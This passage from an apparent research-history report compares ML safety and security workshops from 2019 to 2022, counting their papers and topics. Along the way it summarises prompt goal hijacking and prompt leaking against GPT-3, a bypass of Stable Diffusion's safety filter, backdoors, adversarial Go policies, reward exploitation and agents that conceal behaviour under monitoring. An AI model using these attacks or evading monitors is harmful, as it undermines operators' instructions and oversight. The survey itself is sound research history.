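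Engineers can also accept that a learned component will sometimes fail and build the rest of the system around it. For instance, a runtime monitor can check the component and slow the car if it detects a problem. If the detector fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of those failures, the car has one unhandled failure per million hours. One SafeAI paper proposed such a monitor, a network that predicts crashes.

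### Attacks at SafeAI

The calculation for the monitor assumes that the failures it misses occur by chance. An attacker would look for an input that fools both the detector and the monitor, and then use it every time. The failure rate per hour is then of little use to the engineer, for much the same reason that the average error rate was of little use in Goodfellow's test set attack.

SafeAI's organisers listed no topic on attacks, though their question about how to evaluate systems by their "potential risks and vulnerabilities" could include them, and the topic on reward hacking mentions the corruption of training. AAAI explicitly invited papers on attacks to another workshop at the same conference, on the dependability and security of machine learning, which may be why SafeAI's organisers didn't. SafeAI's programme still had a session on adversarial machine learning, and the best paper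 award went to an IBM team for a method of detecting backdoors. The method groups training examples by the activations they cause inside the network, because a poisoned example gets its label for a different reason from a clean one. Goodfellow gave an invited talk called "Adversarial Robustness for AI Safety", almost the same title as his talk at the Aligned AI workshop in 2017.

| | SafeAI, January 2019 | SafeML, May 2019 |
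|---|---|---|
| What has to be safe | A whole system, including its monitors and human operators | Mainly the learned model or agent |
| Attackers in the topic list | None | None |
| Papers on attacks and defences | 4 of 22, by title | 14 of 35 |
| Papers on privacy | 2, by title | 1 |
| Long-term safety | AGI in the topic list, and a session partly on AGI | 5 papers |
| Formal proceedings | Yes | No |

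The difference in attack papers may reflect the conferences more than the organisers, since adversarial examples were very popular among ICLR attendees. Proceedings may also have mattered, since SafeAI's papers appeared in its *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019), and CSER described such workshops as a place to publish safety research, which then had few venues of its own.

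### Later editions and AISafety

Espinoza and several of the same organisers started a second workshop, AISafety, at IJCAI in Macao on 11 and 12 August 2019. Its organisers wrote in the call that the assumptions behind traditional safety engineering are inadequate for learning systems that act in the physical world with growing autonomy. The topics were the same as SafeAI's except that explainable AI replaced uncertainty. The second day was for the "AI Safety Landscape", an attempt to map the whole field's needs and state of the art.

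At AISafety, alignment researchers published alongside engineers. According to dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019*, John McDermid, a safety engineer at York, gave the invited talk on assuring the safety of autonomous systems. The session on reinforcement learning included a paper by Krakovna and colleagues on penalising side effects and one by Alexander Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli on "conservative agency". Another session was about autonomous vehicles. Judging by their titles, only two of the 20 contributed papers seem to involve an adversary. Both are by Vahid Behzadan and William Hsu, one on exploiting an agent by imitating it and the other on watermarking agents.

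SafeAI met again in New York in February 2020. In their opening slides, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2020), the organisers said the field must be "voraciously interdisciplinary" to be useful. They also warned that anyone could probably criticise any of the day's papers harshly, because each had most likely missed some important issue. The programme committee, listed in SafeAI's *Organizing Committee*, was similarly mixed. It included Krakovna, Stuart Russell, people from Renault, Intel and NVIDIA, and Nathalie Baracaldo, one of the IBM researchers behind the backdoor paper.

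The organisers held another edition in 2021 and announced two workshops for 2022, SafeAI in Vancouver and AISafety in Vienna. By then they had rewritten SafeAI's introduction to ask for systems that are "demonstrably safe". But SafeAI kept its 18 topics from 2019 and AISafety kept its own 18, so neither list had gained an entry for attacks.

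## Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems, the joint workshop at ICLR 2021

Two years after SafeML, ICLR hosted a workshop with both security and safety in its title. In 2020 it had hosted one on security and privacy, *Towards Trustworthy ML*, which met on 26 April, online instead of in Addis Ababa. Nicolas Papernot chaired the 2020 workshop and Florian Tramèr co-chaired it, as they had in Montreal, and Nicholas Carlini was one of the other three organisers.

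They thought that much research on attacks and privacy dealt with problems that suit mathematicians but are hard to translate into threats to real systems. They hoped for progress on five others:

- robustness outside the norm ball, which they called a "toy" problem, much as Goodfellow had
- "stateful" defences, which use what a system knows about its situation (a service that remembers recent queries, for instance, could notice a customer sending thousands of nearly identical pictures)
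- learning methods designed for privacy from the start
- ways to make a system fairer from outside when its owner won't cooperate
- "friendly" attacks, which protect people from systems that invade their privacy or sort them unfairly

The last two reverse the usual threat model, because the system's owner is the adversary and the attacker is protecting someone. Alignment would not help here, because the owner's goals are the problem.

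The organisers did not mention safety in the five problems, the 12 topics of the call or their list of communities to bring together (machine learning, computer security, data privacy, and fairness and ethics). They came closest when they suggested that classifiers in critical applications could "fail gracefully" by answering "don't know". Judging by titles, ten of the 16 accepted papers were about attacks and defences and two were about fairness. The others covered privacy, the politics of adversarial machine learning, corrupted images and a mathematical property of network layers.

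### Safety as a constraint

The joint workshop met online on 7 May 2021 and had a different set of organisers: Xinyun Chen, Cihang Xie, Ali Shafahi, Bo Li, Ding Zhao, Tom Goldstein and Dawn Song. Li and Song had helped to run the computer security workshop at NIPS 2017. In their abstract, *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, the organisers described security researchers as studying "worst-case attacks" on models, which then inspire empirical and certified defences. They said safety researchers look for "safe constraints" that a system should satisfy, such as that a self-driving car should not hit pedestrians.

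At the workshop, Yoshihiro Okawa of Fujitsu Laboratories and four colleagues presented a paper on learning by trial and error without breaking constraints. A constraint is a condition that is either met or broken, such as that a car never comes within one metre of a pedestrian. The later version, *Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance* (2022), defines safety during learning as satisfying explicit constraints on the system's state.

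This definition of safety is narrow, but it can be checked, and it doesn't require designers to write down everything people value. However, it doesn't cover whether a system is useful, since a car that never leaves the garage satisfies the constraint. A more serious problem is that somebody has to think of the constraint in advance. The cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues imagined breaks no written constraint when it knocks over a vase. Most of what SafeML had called specification therefore falls outside the definition.

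A proof that a constraint holds under every disturbance up to some size also covers attackers limited to such disturbances. A guarantee that the constraint holds with high probability offers no such protection because, as in the earlier example of the car with a runtime monitor, attacks don't happen by chance.

### The claim to be first

Earlier workshops had already brought machine learning security and safety together, so the organisers' statement that this one "makes the first attempts towards bridging the gap of these two communities" is not literally true. Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild had security speakers and safety researchers on the same programme in 2016. SafeML, an earlier ICLR workshop, accepted more papers on adversarial examples than on any other subject.

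Researchers outside the machine learning conferences had also combined safety and security. In 2020, DSN, a conference on dependable computer systems, had a workshop that sought guarantees of "reliability, security, safety, and robustness" for systems with learned parts. ICERM, a mathematics institute at Brown University, held a workshop with a similar title, *Safety and Security of Deep Learning*, on 10 and 11 April 2021, four weeks before the ICLR workshop.

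The organisers may have used a narrower sense of the safety community, limited to people who work on constraints for robots and cars, which is Zhao's field. Security workshops had seldom invited these researchers as a group, but some had crossed over before. Uesato and colleagues took their study of crashing simulated cars to the Montreal security workshop in 2018, and SafeAI's engineers had a session on adversarial machine learning in 2019. The organisers claimed less on the workshop's website, where they wrote only that "we aim to bridge the gap" (ICLR, 2021).

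### Fifty papers and nine talks

The 2021 *Call for Papers* lists seven topics. Three concern attacks, defences and the theory behind them, while formal verification and explainable AI could serve either the security or the safety community. The other two are "AI safety for real-world deployment" and "Futuristic concerns about AI safety". The latter is much broader than the definition in the abstract and would have admitted work on existential risk.

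The table below sorts the 50 accepted papers by title, apart from the two described later in this section. A paper counts as security if it concerns someone who attacks a learned system, steals from it or extracts private data, and as safety constraints if it concerns keeping a system within limits when there is no attacker. The programme names the speakers but doesn't give their talk titles, so the talks column is based on each speaker's research.

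| Subject | Invited talks | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 6 | 41 |
| Safety constraints | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |
| Alignment | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 2 | 5 |

Security papers made up 82% of the total. Two of them presented friendly attacks of the kind requested the previous year, one that disrupts deepfake generators and one that poisons a data set so that nobody can train on it without permission. Of the five papers in the last row, three were about uncertainty or unfamiliar data, one was about settings for learning programs and one was about faster verification. The verification paper could arguably go under "both", as could a paper on defending a classifier whose data also shift, but even then only three of the 50 papers would have covered both security and safety.

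SafeML had a better mix of safety and security papers, though it did not claim to bridge the two fields. By Krakovna's count, eight of its 35 papers were on long-term safety, value alignment or safe reinforcement learning. The comparable figure for the 2021 workshop is four of 50.

Organisers also co-wrote three of those four. Zhao co-wrote the paper classed as both and one of the two on safety constraints, and Li and Song co-wrote the alignment paper. Only Okawa's paper came from outside the committee. Organisers co-wrote just five of the 41 security papers, and Goldstein co-wrote four of those. The call seems to have reached security researchers but hardly any of the safety researchers it was meant to bring in, though some may have seen it and preferred to send their work elsewhere.

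The speakers were a similar mixture. Alina Oprea, David Wagner, Zico Kolter, Ben Zhao, Aleksander Madry and Aditi Raghunathan were known for work on attacks or defences. Raquel Urtasun of the University of Toronto, who had led research on self-driving cars at Uber, came closest to the abstract's idea of safety. Alan Yuille worked on computer vision and Christopher Ré on data and learning systems. Madry's talk was probably "Robustness: Data and Features", since Madry (2021) gave a talk with that title at an ICML workshop that summer and SlidesLive has an ICLR 2021 recording under almost the same name.

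An earlier list of *Speakers* included Catherine Olsson of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that sponsored the workshop, but not Zhao from Chicago. In the final *Schedule*, Zhao had a talk and Olsson was only on the closing panel, with Zhao, Madry and Raghunathan. The two contributed talks were on federated learning that is both fair and robust and on RobustBench, a standard test for defences against adversarial examples. Their papers won the two paper prizes.

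### Simulated traffic that looks for crashes

*Accelerated Policy Evaluation with Adaptive Importance Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to using both ideas. Xu and colleagues wanted to estimate, before deployment, how often a driving agent breaks a constraint, such as not crashing, when violations are rare. Uesato and colleagues had searched for dangerous starting conditions, while Xu and colleagues changed what happens at each step of the simulation and learned which changes to make as they went.

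They did this by treating the environment as a second agent. In an ordinary simulation, chance decides whether the car in front brakes. In theirs, the second agent decides, and its habits shift towards whatever leads to crashes. The agent under test does not change. The method repeats four steps:

1. Simulate one step, with the environment agent choosing what happens.
2. Weight the outcome by importance sampling, as Uesato and colleagues did, to correct for choices that the environment agent makes too often or too seldom.
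3. Use the weighted outcome to update the estimated chance of a crash from the current state.
4. Make each choice more or less frequent in proportion to its real likelihood times the estimated chance of a crash after it, but never let its probability fall to zero.

Suppose the car in front brakes hard 1% of the time, and the agent crashes in 9% of those cases and 0.01% of the others. The true crash rate is 0.01 × 0.09 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.1%. Hard braking accounts for about 90% of crashes, so the environment agent learns to make the car in front brake hard 90% of the time.

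Hard braking now happens 90 times as often as it should, so its 9% crash rate is divided by 90, giving 0.1%. Ordinary driving happens about a tenth as often as it should, so its 0.01% crash rate is multiplied by 10, which also gives 0.1%. Once the method has found the right frequencies, every sample gives the same estimate. An attacker would brake hard every time, and the tester would learn that the agent can crash but not how often it does.

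In a small grid world where lava occasionally moves into the way, the rare event had a chance of about 0.4%. Xu and colleagues needed 552 simulated episodes on average, compared with 19,306 for ordinary simulation. Their episodes were about four times as long, so they used about a ninth as many simulated steps. The spread of their estimates was also between a third and two thirds as large.

Xu and colleagues also tested the method at a simulated road junction. When crashes occurred about 6% of the time, it did about as well as ordinary simulation. When they occurred about 0.1% of the time, its estimates varied less than those from ordinary simulation, and it produced crashes in roughly 9% of cases, 90 times the natural rate. This is encouraging because ordinary simulation handles common failures well enough. But a 0.1% crash rate is still high by the standards of real driving, and they left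 smaller probabilities to future work.

The method also assumes that the tester knows how likely each event is. That is reasonable for a simulator, but nobody knows exactly how often pedestrians step into real roads, and any error in that probability carries over into the estimate. The paper has no attacker, so it combines security and safety only loosely, in that the environment behaves rather like an opponent. In June, Xu and colleagues added the words "Learning Adversarial Environments" to the title in a new version, *Accelerated Policy Evaluation* (2021).

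### Teaching an agent not to steal

*Moral Scenarios for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) addresses wrong acts by agents, which constraints handle badly because nobody can list every such act in advance. It uses 15 text adventure games that Infocom wrote in the 1970s and 1980s. Annotators read the source code, an average of 16,000 lines per game, and marked where an action would be good or bad, for whom, and to what degree on a scale up to 3. Theft scored 2 and killing a person 3. The games often give no penalty for either.

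The agent did not see these labels, which were used only to score it. Instead, a language model trained on everyday moral judgements estimated whether each action was immoral. The agent normally chose the action with the highest expected reward, but the method subtracted a fixed penalty from that reward if the language model rated the action more likely than not to be immoral. With a penalty of 5, the expected reward for stealing an eyepatch would drop from 7 to 2, and the agent would choose a harmless action worth 4.

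With the strongest penalty tested, harm to others fell by 22% on average, but progress through the games also fell, from 2.34% of the maximum score to 1.93%. Harm per unit of progress therefore improved by only 5%, and with a milder penalty it got slightly worse. Much of the reduction in harm seems to come from agents achieving less. Per unit of progress, the agents were still more than three times as harmful as the human walkthroughs, though agents that make so little progress are a poor test of any method.

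This paper also raises a security problem. The language model ranked a harmful action above a harmless one only about 71.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An agent that learns to avoid the model's penalties has a reason to find the harmful actions it misses, which is the situation Goodfellow had described at the Aligned AI workshop. If the penalty is to restrain more capable agents, someone will first have to test the language model by attacking it.

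### After the workshop

The organisers do not seem to have published a report on the workshop, and there is no participant's account like Krakovna's of SafeML. The clearest later result is *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), a version of Hendrycks and colleagues' benchmark published at NeurIPS. They had already been working together, so little of the collaboration can be credited to the workshop.

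The workshop does not appear to have had a second edition. The same website hosted another workshop that summer, CVPR's *Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems and Online Challenges* (2021). The CVPR workshop's organisers mentioned self-driving cars as a reason to defend against attacks, but invited experts in computer vision, security and robust learning, not in AI safety.

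The organisers of a 2023 ICLR workshop on backdoors listed the joint workshop under *Related Workshops*, between meetings on adversarial machine learning and trustworthy systems. They left out SafeML, Aligned AI and the Reliable Machine Learning series. A list for backdoor researchers will naturally favour security, but the joint workshop also fitted easily because 41 of its 50 papers were on security.

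## The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022

The NeurIPS workshop, held online on 9 December 2022, treated attacks as one part of machine learning safety. The ICLR organisers had earlier tried to join two communities under one title and received mostly security papers. NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* lists Dan Hendrycks, Victoria (Viktoriya) Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini as organisers. Three of them were known for security work. Carlini had spent years breaking defences, and Song and Steinhardt had helped to run the computer security workshop at NIPS 2017. Krakovna had co-organised SafeML.

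The organizers took the workshop's structure from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which three of them had written with John Schulman of OpenAI. The paper sorted the field's open problems into four areas. Schulman had previously worked with Steinhardt on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and *Unsolved Problems* described its list as a revised and expanded version of such earlier agendas, written with five years of hindsight.

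### Four areas

Hendrycks and colleagues define their subject as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from events that are individually rare but do great harm. The four areas are:

- Robustness, which means withstanding hazards. These include attackers and "Black Swans", extreme events that nobody has prepared for. A self-driving car, for instance, should ignore a stop sign printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer.
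- Monitoring, which means noticing hazards. It covers unusual inputs, malicious users, models that misreport how sure they are, and behaviour that a model's designers don't know about.
- Alignment, which means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely.
- Systemic safety, which means reducing dangers in a system's surroundings, for example by using machine learning to defend computers or to help officials make decisions.

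A footnote illustrates the scheme with a wet floor. The risk is the product of how common the hazard is, how exposed people are to it, and how much harm it does. A fan that dries the floor faster represents systemic safety, and a warning sign that people heed represents monitoring. Robustness is represented by the physical toughness that puts young adults at less risk than the elderly. The footnote describes alignment as making the system itself less hazardous, but gives no wet-floor example of it.

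Hendrycks and colleagues also compare safety research to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, with each slice covering holes in the others. This works well for accidents, but an attacker will look for a weakness that all the layers share.

### Where the security topics went

Attacks on a finished model fell under robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues asked researchers not to focus too heavily on small changes to an input, much as Goodfellow and Evans had in 2018. Someone evading a copyright filter, for instance, can rotate the picture. They wanted more work on attacks that people can see and on attacks unfamiliar to the defender. They also thought researchers had neglected advantages that some realistic defenders have. A company that never releases its model may be able to stop attackers who can query it only a few times or not at all, and a car with several cameras can check whether they agree.

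The workshop classed malicious use under monitoring, because a person misusing a system has a reason to try something new, which a detector of unusual behaviour might catch. Such a detector needs a very low false alarm rate. Suppose one in 10,000 requests to a chatbot is malicious, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it catches 95 of the 100 malicious ones and raises 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, and the people checking them will soon stop paying attention.

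The workshop also placed backdoors under monitoring, in a section on hidden functionality. One example is a face recognition system that lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The section also covers abilities that nobody deliberately added. The language model GPT-3 became able to do arithmetic as its makers scaled it up, although they had not trained it specifically for this. Users of another model found after its release that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request greatly improved its pictures.

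Grouping backdoors with unexpected capabilities, such as arithmetic, makes sense for a tester because ordinary tests can miss both. But only backdoors have an attacker who will redesign them once a detector exists. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggested contests in which researchers play both attackers and auditors. They also thought that advanced agents might come to conceal things without any attacker, if deception helped them win human approval. Simulated organisms had already evolved to "play dead" when monitored and to behave differently afterwards.

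Research on attacks also appears under alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues repeated Goodfellow's argument, made at the Aligned AI workshop, about agents that exploit errors in learned rewards. They concluded that researchers should make learned rewards robust to attack and regularly test them for loopholes.

AISec's organisers would have called the last topic, cyberdefence, a security application. Hendrycks and colleagues counted it as safety because a well-aligned system is still dangerous if someone can take control of it through ordinary software bugs, and because models that write code might one day make hacking much easier. They recommended clearly defensive work, such as detecting intruders and repairing insecure code, because attackers might gain an advantage over defenders, and offensive and defensive security might overlap less in future.

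They also scored each problem from one to three for importance, neglect and tractability. Adversarial robustness got the lowest score for neglect, which they gave to the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Machine learning for cybersecurity got the highest scores for both neglect and tractability. They wrote that there was "very little research on deep learning for cybersecurity". This may have been true of the main machine learning conferences, but the Deep Learning and Security Workshop had published 11 papers on the subject in 2018 alone.

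### Compared with SafeML

SafeML's organisers had divided safety into specification, robustness and assurance. The two schemes overlap a good deal, since alignment covers much of specification and monitoring covers much of assurance. They differ mainly in their treatment of attackers and neighbouring fields.

| Topic | SafeML, 2019 | ML Safety Workshop, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete objectives | Specification | Alignment |
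| Attacks on a finished model | Not listed | Robustness |
| Backdoors and malicious use | Not listed | Monitoring |
| Interpretability | Assurance | Monitoring |
| Interruptibility | Assurance | Alignment |
| Cyberdefence | Not listed | Systemic safety |
| Privacy | Assurance | A related field |
| Fairness | Specification | Mostly a related field |

Hendrycks and colleagues left privacy and fairness off their main list for reasons of scope, though they said they strongly supported work on both and named fairness among the values that a system might learn. They also added attackers, which made their version of safety broader than SafeML's on security, but it was narrower on harms to individuals.

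### The claim to be first

The organisers said, in a post for readers already interested in existential risk, that to their knowledge theirs was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risk. Earlier workshops had come close. The 2016 workshop in Barcelona received funding from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, although no talk title mentioned the subject. Allan Dafoe may have raised it in his talk at the NIPS 2017 security workshop. The ICLR 2021 workshop's call invited papers on "futuristic concerns". Nine months before the NeurIPS workshop, SafeAI had asked for ways to "bridge short-term with long-term issues", but it was held at AAAI, a general AI conference rather than a machine learning one.

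None of these workshops made existential risk a main theme, so the claim is reasonable if it depends on the word "emphasise". But the new workshop's official description does not use the term either. It refers to "long-term and long-tail safety risks", and a NeurIPS attendee who read only this might not have guessed that existential risk was a theme. The organisers seem to have chosen their words to suit their readers, which may also explain the title "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild".

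The talks do little to support the claim. Sharon Li spoke on distribution shift, Bo Li on combining learning with reasoning, Dorsa Sadigh on aligning robots' representations with people's, David Krueger on why specifications fail, and David Bau on editing a model's knowledge. Only Sam Bowman's "What's the deal with AI safety?" has a title broad enough to suggest existential risk. No title mentions attackers, even though three of the organisers had worked in security. NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022) lists Sharon Li, Bo Li and Sadigh as the panellists.

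Krueger, Orpheus Lummis and Joshua Clymer also hosted an informal meeting at the conference for people interested in safety. The suggested topics included governance, interpretability and "Concrete Threat Models" (NeurIPS, 2022). The SafeML organisers, by contrast, had not asked for threat models.

### The prizes

The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for papers that explained their relevance to existential risk. By comparison, the security workshop at NIPS 2017 had advertised a single award of $1,000.

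To win a prize from the second half, authors had to explain the connection adequately and engage with existing arguments about existential risk or strategies for reducing it, though they did not have to agree with the arguments. The ML Safety Newsletter described the subject slightly more broadly, as reducing "catastrophic or existential risks from AI", and gave a deadline of 30 September. It also advertised a separate $50,000 contest at NeurIPS to detect backdoors designed to be hard to find, which is similar to the competition between attackers and auditors that Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed.

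Neither announcement names the funder. The same issue of the newsletter names the FTX Future Fund as the sponsor of another competition, for essays on the future of AI, but does not connect the fund with the workshop.

Paying for risk statements is open to a general problem that Hendrycks and colleagues had themselves described. A measure that people are rewarded for tends to stop measuring what it should, and one of their examples was academics who chase citation counts instead of doing useful research. Similarly, an author with a finished paper on image classifiers could add a page about human extinction and collect a prize without changing the research. The rule about engaging with existing arguments makes this harder, because the author has at least to read them. The separate fund for the best papers also meant that nobody needed to write about extinction to win a prize for good technical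 work. A list of winners could not show whether the prizes changed what anyone worked on afterwards.

### What the organisers accepted

The organisers accepted at least 125 papers, compared with 50 at the joint ICLR workshop and 35 at SafeML. The table classifies the first 125 papers in the programme based on their titles and abstracts.

| Subject | Posters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, defences and privacy | 47 | 38% |
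| Attacks and natural disturbances together | 5 | 4% |
| Alignment, including rewards, side effects and human feedback | 20 | 16% |
| Other subjects, such as unfamiliar inputs, uncertainty, interpretability and bias | 53 | 42% |

The share of papers on attacks was about the same as at SafeML, where 40% were on adversarial examples, and about half the share at the ICLR workshop. The share on alignment was close to the 14% that Krakovna counted at SafeML for long-term safety and value alignment. At ICLR, it was one paper in 50. The new workshop's proportions were similar to SafeML's, but it had four times as many alignment papers. Its organisers had connections to safety researchers that the ICLR organisers mostly lacked, and the prize money may also have helped attract alignment papers.

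Almost nobody presented work on cyberdefence, despite its high scores in the 2021 paper. One poster reviewed how researchers had evaluated more than 100 methods of detecting malware and found that inconsistent benchmarks made them hard to compare. Another described an attack on a malware detector trained for the study. People who build malware detectors already had AISec and the larger security conferences, and calling their work "systemic safety" gave them little reason to bring it to this workshop instead.

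Only one of the 125 abstracts uses the term "X-risk", and it is from a philosophical paper by Paul de Font-Reaulx on agents whose aims change during their lives. This count is weak evidence about the prizes, because authors could put a risk statement in the body of the paper instead.

### Attacks on Go programs and language models

The programme does not mark the prize winners. Several papers are still good examples of how security and safety met at the workshop.

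Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. They trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not adapt in response. The attacker won more than 99% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead, and more than half when KataGo searched enough to be nearly superhuman. Human amateurs easily beat the attacker. It won against KataGo by getting the program to end the game early, when the score favoured the attacker.

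This weakness is narrow and does not mean that KataGo usually plays badly, but measures of average playing strength miss this kind of error, as they do with Goodfellow's test set attack. Stuart Russell, a co-author, had presented earlier work on such attacks at the ICML 2019 security workshop, where the new paper would have fit equally well.

Fabio Perez and Ian Ribeiro studied two attacks on GPT-3. In goal hijacking, a user's text makes the model abandon the task its designer set and do something else. For example, if a company tells a model to translate whatever customers type, a customer might type an instruction to ignore that and write an insult. In prompt leaking, the user gets the model to reveal the designer's instructions. Perez and Ribeiro found that users could "easily" misalign the model with simple handwritten inputs. "Misalign" is a safety term for what a security researcher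 would call an exploit. A year later, AISec gave its best paper award to a study of a related attack.

Javier Rando and colleagues, including Florian Tramèr, who had co-chaired two security workshops, reverse-engineered the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They found that the filter was easy to bypass and that it tried to block sexual images but ignored violence and gore. They argued that companies should publish and document such filters so that outsiders can help improve them.

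### Attacks that look like success

The paper by Zuxin Liu and colleagues came closest to what the ICLR organisers had wanted, and two of those organisers, Bo Li and Ding Zhao, co-wrote it. They studied agents that maximise a reward while obeying a safety constraint, and asked what happens when an attacker tampers with the agent's observations. They found that raising the reward was a strong attack, though an attacker might be expected to try to lower it.

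Suppose a delivery robot gets more reward for going faster but must stay below 10 km/h, so it learns to travel at just under 10. If an attacker makes its speed sensor read 2 km/h too low, the robot speeds up to almost 12. It breaks the limit but gets more reward, so an operator who monitors only the reward would think it was doing unusually well. Liu and colleagues proposed a form of adversarial training as a defence.

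A poster by Lev McKinney and colleagues, including Krueger and Gleave, examined how learned rewards can fail without an attacker. Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the behaviour of the agent trained alongside it. McKinney and colleagues instead used the finished reward to train new agents from scratch, and in some cases the new agents failed to learn the intended behaviour. How badly they failed could depend on the design of the reward model and on the data. The usual test therefore does not check whether a reward model can be reused to train new agents.

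Two posters fit the monitoring area. Kevin Wang and colleagues, including Steinhardt, worked out how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to". They traced the answer, "Anna", to 28 attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between words, and sorted the heads into seven classes. Their tests supported the explanation but showed gaps in it.

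Stephen Casper and colleagues wrote a program that searches for ordinary images that make a classifier give an unrelated answer when pasted into another image. They compared it with other interpretability tools by testing which could rediscover backdoors planted in a network. Hendrycks and colleagues had recommended this kind of test because a tester cannot otherwise know what a detector has missed.

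### The other workshop that day

Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning (TSRML) also met online at NeurIPS on 9 December. TSRML (2022) began with security, privacy, fairness, transparency and ethics, and gave examples such as discrimination against marginalised groups and the leaking of medical records. Its organisers claimed to be the first to try to connect machine learning researchers with people working on security, privacy, fairness, ethics and game theory. The ICLR organisers had made nearly the same claim in 2021 about security and safety. Safety was not among the communities TSRML aimed to connect, though its organisers mentioned reducing the risk of "unintended behaviors" in sophisticated models.

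The organisers said that workshops on adversarial robustness, unlike theirs, had no central theme of social responsibility. But according to the *Schedule*, four of their own six contributed talks were about attacks or robustness, one was about privacy and one was about explaining models in conversation. No title mentions fairness, although some of the eight invited speakers may have discussed it.

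Sadigh gave a talk and sat on a panel at both workshops. One paper, on attacks that alter the links in a network of data, was a poster at the ML Safety Workshop and a contributed talk at TSRML. TSRML's papers were non-archival, and its *Call for Papers* allowed authors to submit them to other workshops. Song, an organiser of the ML Safety Workshop, had also helped to organise a workshop on socially responsible machine learning in April, along with Bo Li (ICLR, 2022).

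TSRML's page of *Related Workshops* suggests much less contact. It lists 11 meetings, including AISec, the security workshops at NIPS 2017 and ICML 2019, five on adversarial learning or robustness at vision and data mining conferences, and one on formal verification. Only one, the joint ICLR workshop of 2021, has "safety" in its title, and 82% of its papers were about security. The page does not list the ML Safety Workshop, SafeML, Aligned AI, SafeAI or Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild.

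The organisers may have drawn up the list before they knew the ML Safety Workshop would take place, but this does not explain why older workshops are missing. The list also contains no workshop mainly about fairness or ethics, although both were central to TSRML's stated purpose. It probably reflects the organisers' background in attacks and defences more than a considered view of which fields were related.

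The 2023 ICLR workshop on backdoors published a similar list, also called *Related Workshops*. It includes TSRML but not the ML Safety Workshop, although Hendrycks and colleagues had made backdoors one of their main monitoring problems. The other seven entries appear on TSRML's list in almost the same order, so one group may well have copied from the other. The two lists are therefore little more than one piece of evidence that security researchers overlooked the safety workshops.

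## What the workshops shared and where they differed

Safety workshops and security workshops both treated attacks on learned systems as part of their subject, but they differed on what else to include. In the comparison below, all four safety calls for papers cover distribution shift, badly specified objectives and human oversight, while none of the six security calls covers any of these topics.

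### Eleven calls and ten topics

The four safety calls are the one Steinhardt sent out for the NIPS 2016 edition of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, the text NIPS published for Aligned Artificial Intelligence, the text ICLR published for SafeML, and the ML Safety Workshop call. For the last, the table uses both the description NeurIPS published and the organisers' longer announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022).

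The six security calls are for AISec 2017, the NIPS 2017 computer security workshop (its *Call for Papers*), the first Deep Learning and Security Workshop (from IEEE), and the NeurIPS 2018, ICML 2019 and ICLR 2020 workshops. The joint ICLR 2021 workshop has its own row, based on its *Call for Papers* and the abstract ICLR published.

The coding is this report's own, and another reader might fill in some cells differently. It follows these rules:

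- A topic gets a tick if the organisers named it or something that plainly means the same. An open invitation to send work on "any aspect" of a subject doesn't count.
- A general mention of adversaries counts as attacks at test time but not as poisoning.
- Backdoors count as poisoning, because attackers often plant them through the training data.
- Long-term risk requires a reference to the long term or to more advanced future systems.
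- A question mark means a doubtful case, which the main calculations leave out.

| Call | Attacks at test time | Poisoning | Privacy | Machine learning for security | Distribution shift | Misspecified objectives | Human oversight | Interpretability | Fairness | Long-term risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable ML, NIPS 2016 | ✓ | ? | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| Aligned AI, NIPS 2017 | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ? |
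| SafeML, ICLR 2019 | ? | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| ML Safety, NeurIPS 2022 | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Joint workshop, ICLR 2021 | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | ? | – | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| AISec 2017 | ✓ | ? | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Computer security, NIPS 2017 | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | ? |
| DLS 2018 | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Security, NeurIPS 2018 | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
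| Security and privacy, ICML 2019 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ | – | – |
| Trustworthy ML, ICLR 2020 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ | – |

Every call for papers except SafeML's lists attacks at test time, and 40% of the papers SafeML accepted were about them. Poisoning distinguishes the safety and security workshops more clearly, since four of the six security calls list it but only one safety call does, from 2022. Until then, safety organisers mostly thought of the attacker as someone who sends a strange input to a finished system.

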